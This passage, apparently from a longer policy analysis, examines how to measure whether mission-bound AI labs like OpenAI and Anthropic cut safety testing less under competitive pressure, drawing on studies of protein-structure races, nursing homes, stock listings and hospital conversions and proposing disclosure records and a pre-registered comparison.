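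Adding Mistral would separate ownership form from funding in the sample, because Mistral isn't mission-bound yet depends on customers and investors. But that separation would rest entirely on one company, which is also further from the frontier than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How much a perfect ranking would prove

A simpler test ignores the other traits and ranks the six labs by *R*. There are 15 ways to choose two labs out of six, and if ownership form made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to be the two that race least. The probability that OpenAI and Anthropic would be that pair by chance is therefore 1/15, or about 0.067. This is the smallest one-sided p-value the test can produce, so even that result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

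With Mistral included, there are 21 possible pairs of labs. The p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048, if the two mission-bound labs ranked first and second, but 2/21, or about 0.095, if they ranked first and third. To get below 0.01 with two mission-bound labs, we would need at least 15 labs in total.

The calculation also assumes that the mission-bound label was assigned at random, but the founders chose it. Even if a low p-value made luck an unlikely explanation for the ranking, the founders' beliefs or the labs' funding could still explain it.

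Waiting for more releases doesn't help much. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that labs' true responses to pressure vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to ownership, and that the error in measuring a lab's response from one release has a standard deviation of 30 points. The table gives the standard error of the difference in average response between mission-bound labs and the rest.

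| Labs | Releases per lab | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mission-bound, 4 others | 5 | 21 points |
| 2 mission-bound, 4 others | 20 | 18 points |
| 2 mission-bound, 4 others | Unlimited | 17 points |
| 4 mission-bound, 8 others | 5 | 15 points |

Doubling the number of labs from six to twelve improves the estimate more than adding any number of releases from the original six. With only six labs, a true difference of 25 points would be not much more than one and a half times the standard error, however many releases are included.

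### Rivals that respond

Anyone who estimates *γ* this way has to assume that a lab's ownership form affects only its own precautions. In the earlier two-lab example, a better owner at one lab made its rival more careful too, so the gap between them understated the effect. More data would only let us measure the same small gap more precisely.

Economists usually deal with interference by comparing separate markets. A nursing home in Ohio doesn't compete with one in Oregon, so a change of owner in Ohio doesn't affect the Oregon home. Frontier AI labs all sell in much the same market, so economists have no separate market to compare it with.

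Rival pressure also depends partly on what the lab itself does. Suppose rivals launch models at random, once every 30 days on average. A lab that tests for 60 days then has an 86% chance of a rival launching during its tests, compared with 49% for a lab that tests for 20 days. If we counted those launches as pressure, longer tests would be associated with higher pressure, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that pressure makes labs more careful. Measuring pressure on the day testing begins avoids this mistake.

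### Labs that don't publish

Unequal disclosure is an even bigger problem for the estimate. Among the labs compared earlier, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published usable testing times for several models, and both are mission-bound. From their data we could at best estimate *β* + *γ*, the response of a mission-bound lab. We couldn't work out *γ* because we have no estimate of *β*, the response of an ordinary lab. Press reports can't fill the gap, since staff at some labs are much more likely to talk to reporters than staff at others.

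Partial disclosure may not show whether mission-bound labs race less than others either. Suppose the two mission-bound labs cut their testing by 25% on average under pressure. Two of the four other labs report an average cut of 40%, and the remaining two publish nothing. The average cut across those four labs could be anywhere from 20%, if the two that publish nothing made no cuts, to 70%, if they stopped testing entirely. The mission-bound labs could therefore be racing slightly more than the others or far less.

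### Protein structures and the race to publish

Economists have measured racing well in at least one field. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, so a team that keeps refining its work may lose to a less careful one.

Biologists deposit protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known before the work began. Structures with high predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams. Teams also finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

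Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about being first. About 19% of these groups' structures appear in a published paper, compared with 83% for other labs. Hill and Stein's equation has the same form as the one for AI labs, with a term that multiplies a protein's importance by the type of group.

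Hill and Stein's coefficients imply that quality was about 0.65 standard deviations lower for important proteins than for unimportant ones at ordinary labs, and 0.26 lower at the structural-genomics groups. They attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. Competition also shortened the work on important structures by more than four months. The two types of group produced similar quality on unimportant proteins, where few rivals were working.

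The structural-genomics groups raced less but were still faster overall, by more than a year on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper.

The structural-genomics groups are the best evidence from outside AI that weaker incentives to be first can reduce racing, rather than just making work more careful in general. But they don't isolate the effect of ownership form, because they also had a different mission, different careers, and public funding that depended less on beating anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual charters but still need customers and investors, who prefer the best model.

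### Nursing homes, stock market listings and hospitals

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms typically have strong incentives to raise profits quickly. They bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data, which covered 2000 to 2017.

Comparing each home with its own past removed the effect of its permanent traits, as the lab effect does in the equation for AI. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. In a simple before-and-after comparison, deaths rose by about 2%. To correct for the change in patients, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. Living close to a home that private equity owns makes a patient more likely to go there, but shouldn't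 otherwise affect her health. With this correction, deaths within 90 days of a patient's stay rose by 11%.

An AI lab could similarly hide a cut in testing. If it released smaller improvements after a change of owner, shorter tests might look reasonable, so an outsider would have to compare models with similar risks to detect the cut.

Gupta and colleagues also cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that private equity increased the availability of nurses where nursing homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Competition doesn't always reduce quality, so we shouldn't assume that *β* is negative before measuring it.

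The effect of a stock market listing is hard to isolate mainly because companies choose when to list, often after a breakthrough. A later decline in innovation may just be a return to normal. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list but then withdrew. Because companies tend to withdraw when the market falls, he used movements in the Nasdaq index just after each filing as a source of chance variation in which companies listed. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that the average quality of patents, measured by citations, fell by about 40% in the five years after a listing, but stayed about the same at companies that remained private.

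Many inventors also left after a listing. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), found that the decline was smaller and inventors were less likely to leave when the chief executive also chaired the board, which probably protected managers from shareholders. Anthropic's founders have even stronger protection, so listing might change Anthropic less than it changes a typical company. But patents measure how original a company's research is, and a company could do less original research without testing its products less.

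Hospital conversions are the closest match to a lab changing its legal form. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha studied 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010, with 631 other hospitals as controls. They compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after, excluding the conversion year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that profit margins rose by 2.2% at the converted hospitals and 0.4% at the controls, with no meaningful change in quality or death rates. Jha concluded that a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction," according to Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

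Older studies of hospital conversions in the 1990s generally found higher death rates. Joynt and her co-authors point out that those conversions took place before national programmes began publishing data on hospital quality. If publication made the difference, disclosure could matter more for AI safety than ownership form does, though much else in American medicine changed over the same years.

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found a worse result for 258 hospitals that moved from public to private control. It estimates about 920 additional deaths a year, along with $694 million in annual savings for local governments. The two hospital studies don't contradict each other, because losing a government owner is a different change from becoming for-profit.

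Organisations may also have been changing before they converted. Nursing homes that switched from for-profit to nonprofit status generally improved both before and after the switch, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. OpenAI's release intervals were already shrinking before its 2025 conversion.

These studies make it plausible that owners' incentives affect quality that customers can't easily see. The effect ranges from none to serious, depending on the industry and the kind of owner, so none of the figures can be applied to AI. The studies' designs are more useful because they help identify what is missing from the public data on AI labs.

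| Study | Feature that made the design work | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | More than 20,000 comparable structures with objective quality scores | A few dozen major releases, with system cards that the labs write |
| Gupta and colleagues | Local markets, and patients who choose a home partly by distance | One shared market, and no similar accident that assigns models to owners |
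| Bernstein | Companies that withdrew a listing because the market fell | One completed listing, and none withdrawn |
| Joynt, Orav and Jha | 237 conversions and 631 controls | A handful of ownership changes since 2014 |

A stock market crash could allow a comparison closer to Bernstein's design. If share prices collapsed in 2027 and OpenAI withdrew its planned listing for that reason, we could compare a listed Anthropic with an OpenAI that stayed private mostly by chance, although this would still be only one pair of companies.

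### The records that would help

Three kinds of record would improve the estimate, and the most valuable is a dated testing log for each major release. It would list when each test began and ended, which version of the model the lab tested, when most staff got access and when the public did. METR's account of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already gives several of these dates, so publishing them is clearly possible.

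Outsiders also need to know how many business days each external evaluator had access. They need each lab's safety share, measured under one definition and preferably every week, to see whether it falls when a rival launches a model. A competitor could not learn how to build a better model from any of these figures.

Existing rules will produce some relevant information, but mostly not these records.

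| Source | What it covers | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model, and how far outside evaluators took part | Public | Since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal deployment, normally every three months | State emergency office | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety policies and serious incidents, much as in California | Partly public | From 1 January 2027 |
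| EU Code of Practice | Detailed report on each model's risks and tests | EU AI Office; the public may get a summary | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Securities filings | Spending, large contracts and risks that matter to investors | Public | Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially all three kinds of record | Depends on their agreements with each lab | Depends on each lab |

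SB 53 applies to large developers whatever their ownership form, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have to publish something about each new frontier model. That should reduce the imbalance in disclosure. But a lab can describe how far outsiders took part without giving the number of days, and the law doesn't require it to disclose a safety share. California will publish annual summaries of serious incidents from 2027, but it will combine and anonymise the data, so nobody can use the summaries to compare labs.

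New York's law gives labs 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Faster incident reports are useful for safety but provide little information about testing schedules. Illinois's SB 315, like any other state law, will help isolate the effect of ownership only if it requires labs of every ownership form to publish dates and amounts.

The EU's AI Office is in a much better position than the public to compare labs. It should receive comparable reports from the five labs that have signed the Code's safety chapter, which have several ownership forms. It could publish a table of their testing periods without revealing any test results. But only two of the five labs are mission-bound, so even a table that ranked those two first would have a one in ten probability of arising by chance.

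American agencies could do something similar for any models they receive under the June 2026 executive order, since they will know exactly when they received each one.

Securities filings are most informative about compute growth. Citing Anthropic's S-1, Hindustan Times reports that the company finalised its Amazon agreement in April 2026 and its SpaceX agreements between May and October. Outsiders could use such dates from several labs to check whether a lab tends to sign contracts soon after a rival does. The filings can also reveal delays, as Anthropic's did.

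Anthropic identified itself in its S-1 as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that includes newly listed companies of any size. It therefore has 90 days after the end of the year to file its annual report and 45 days after the end of a quarter to file a quarterly report. OpenAI will also have to publish a prospectus if it lists in 2027.

Embedded evaluators could see all the data needed for the equation, but the public will learn only what the evaluators are free to publish. Anthropic made redactions to METR's review, for example, though ETV Bharat reports that this review was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. An agreement that protects technical details but guarantees the publication of testing dates would avoid a similar problem. Anthropic said in early November that it would soon publish its own analysis of its pace, which will be more useful if it includes testing dates.

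### A comparison with rules fixed in advance

The estimate of how OpenAI's conversion affected its release cadence changed sign depending on which releases counted. To prevent that, a group independent of the labs could publish its rules before it sees the data:

1. Fix the list of labs on 1 January 2027. Use all seven from the first table, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the mission-bound labs.
2. Count major releases by the rule in the section on release dates. Leave out any launch whose date a government determined, and any within six months after a change of ownership form.
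3. Measure one main outcome, the number of business days between an outside evaluator's first access to a near-final model and its public launch. With six outcomes, someone could pick the one that suited them.
4. Record rival pressure on the day the evaluator gets access. It is 1 if a rival has released a model in the previous 30 days that beats the lab's best public model on the current edition of Epoch's index, and 0 otherwise.
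5. Compute *R* for each lab from its median testing time with and without pressure, then rank the labs.
6. If a lab doesn't publish its dates, give the result twice, once as if it never cut its tests and once as if it dropped them completely.
7. State in advance what each result would mean. OpenAI and Anthropic in the first two places would support the view that ownership form restrains racing. A ranking that followed the labs' positions on Epoch's index would support the competition view.

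The group should also state what it will do if a lab gets a new leader. If *R* changes soon afterwards while the lab's ownership form and market position stay the same, that would support the founder view.

Each lab needs at least one release made under pressure and one made without it, which would take a while to collect. At their recent pace, Anthropic would make about 13 major releases in two years, OpenAI 11, Google 8, xAI 5 and Meta 2, so Meta might not have both kinds by the end of 2028. DeepSeek and Mistral may not give outside evaluators early access, in which case they would have no testing times to compare.

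A survey experiment would be quicker. Hill and Stein asked scientists about hypothetical projects and randomly varied how competitive each one seemed. When scientists believed a project was very competitive, they planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks. Researchers could describe a model to safety staff at several AI labs, tell a random half of them that a rival was about to launch a better one, and ask everyone how long they would test the model described.

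Random assignment would make estimates of how each lab responds to pressure much easier to trust, but the number of labs would stay the same. Staff might also answer more cautiously than their managers would act, and some labs would probably refuse to take part.

Another kind of evidence doesn't depend on the number of labs. Suppose an embedded evaluator recorded that OpenAI's managers wanted to shorten a test a week after Google had released a better model, and that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee stopped them. If we also knew that the committee hadn't simply carried out what Altman already wanted, the record would establish that ownership form had reduced racing on that occasion, even if nobody could estimate *γ*. We still wouldn't know how often this happens.
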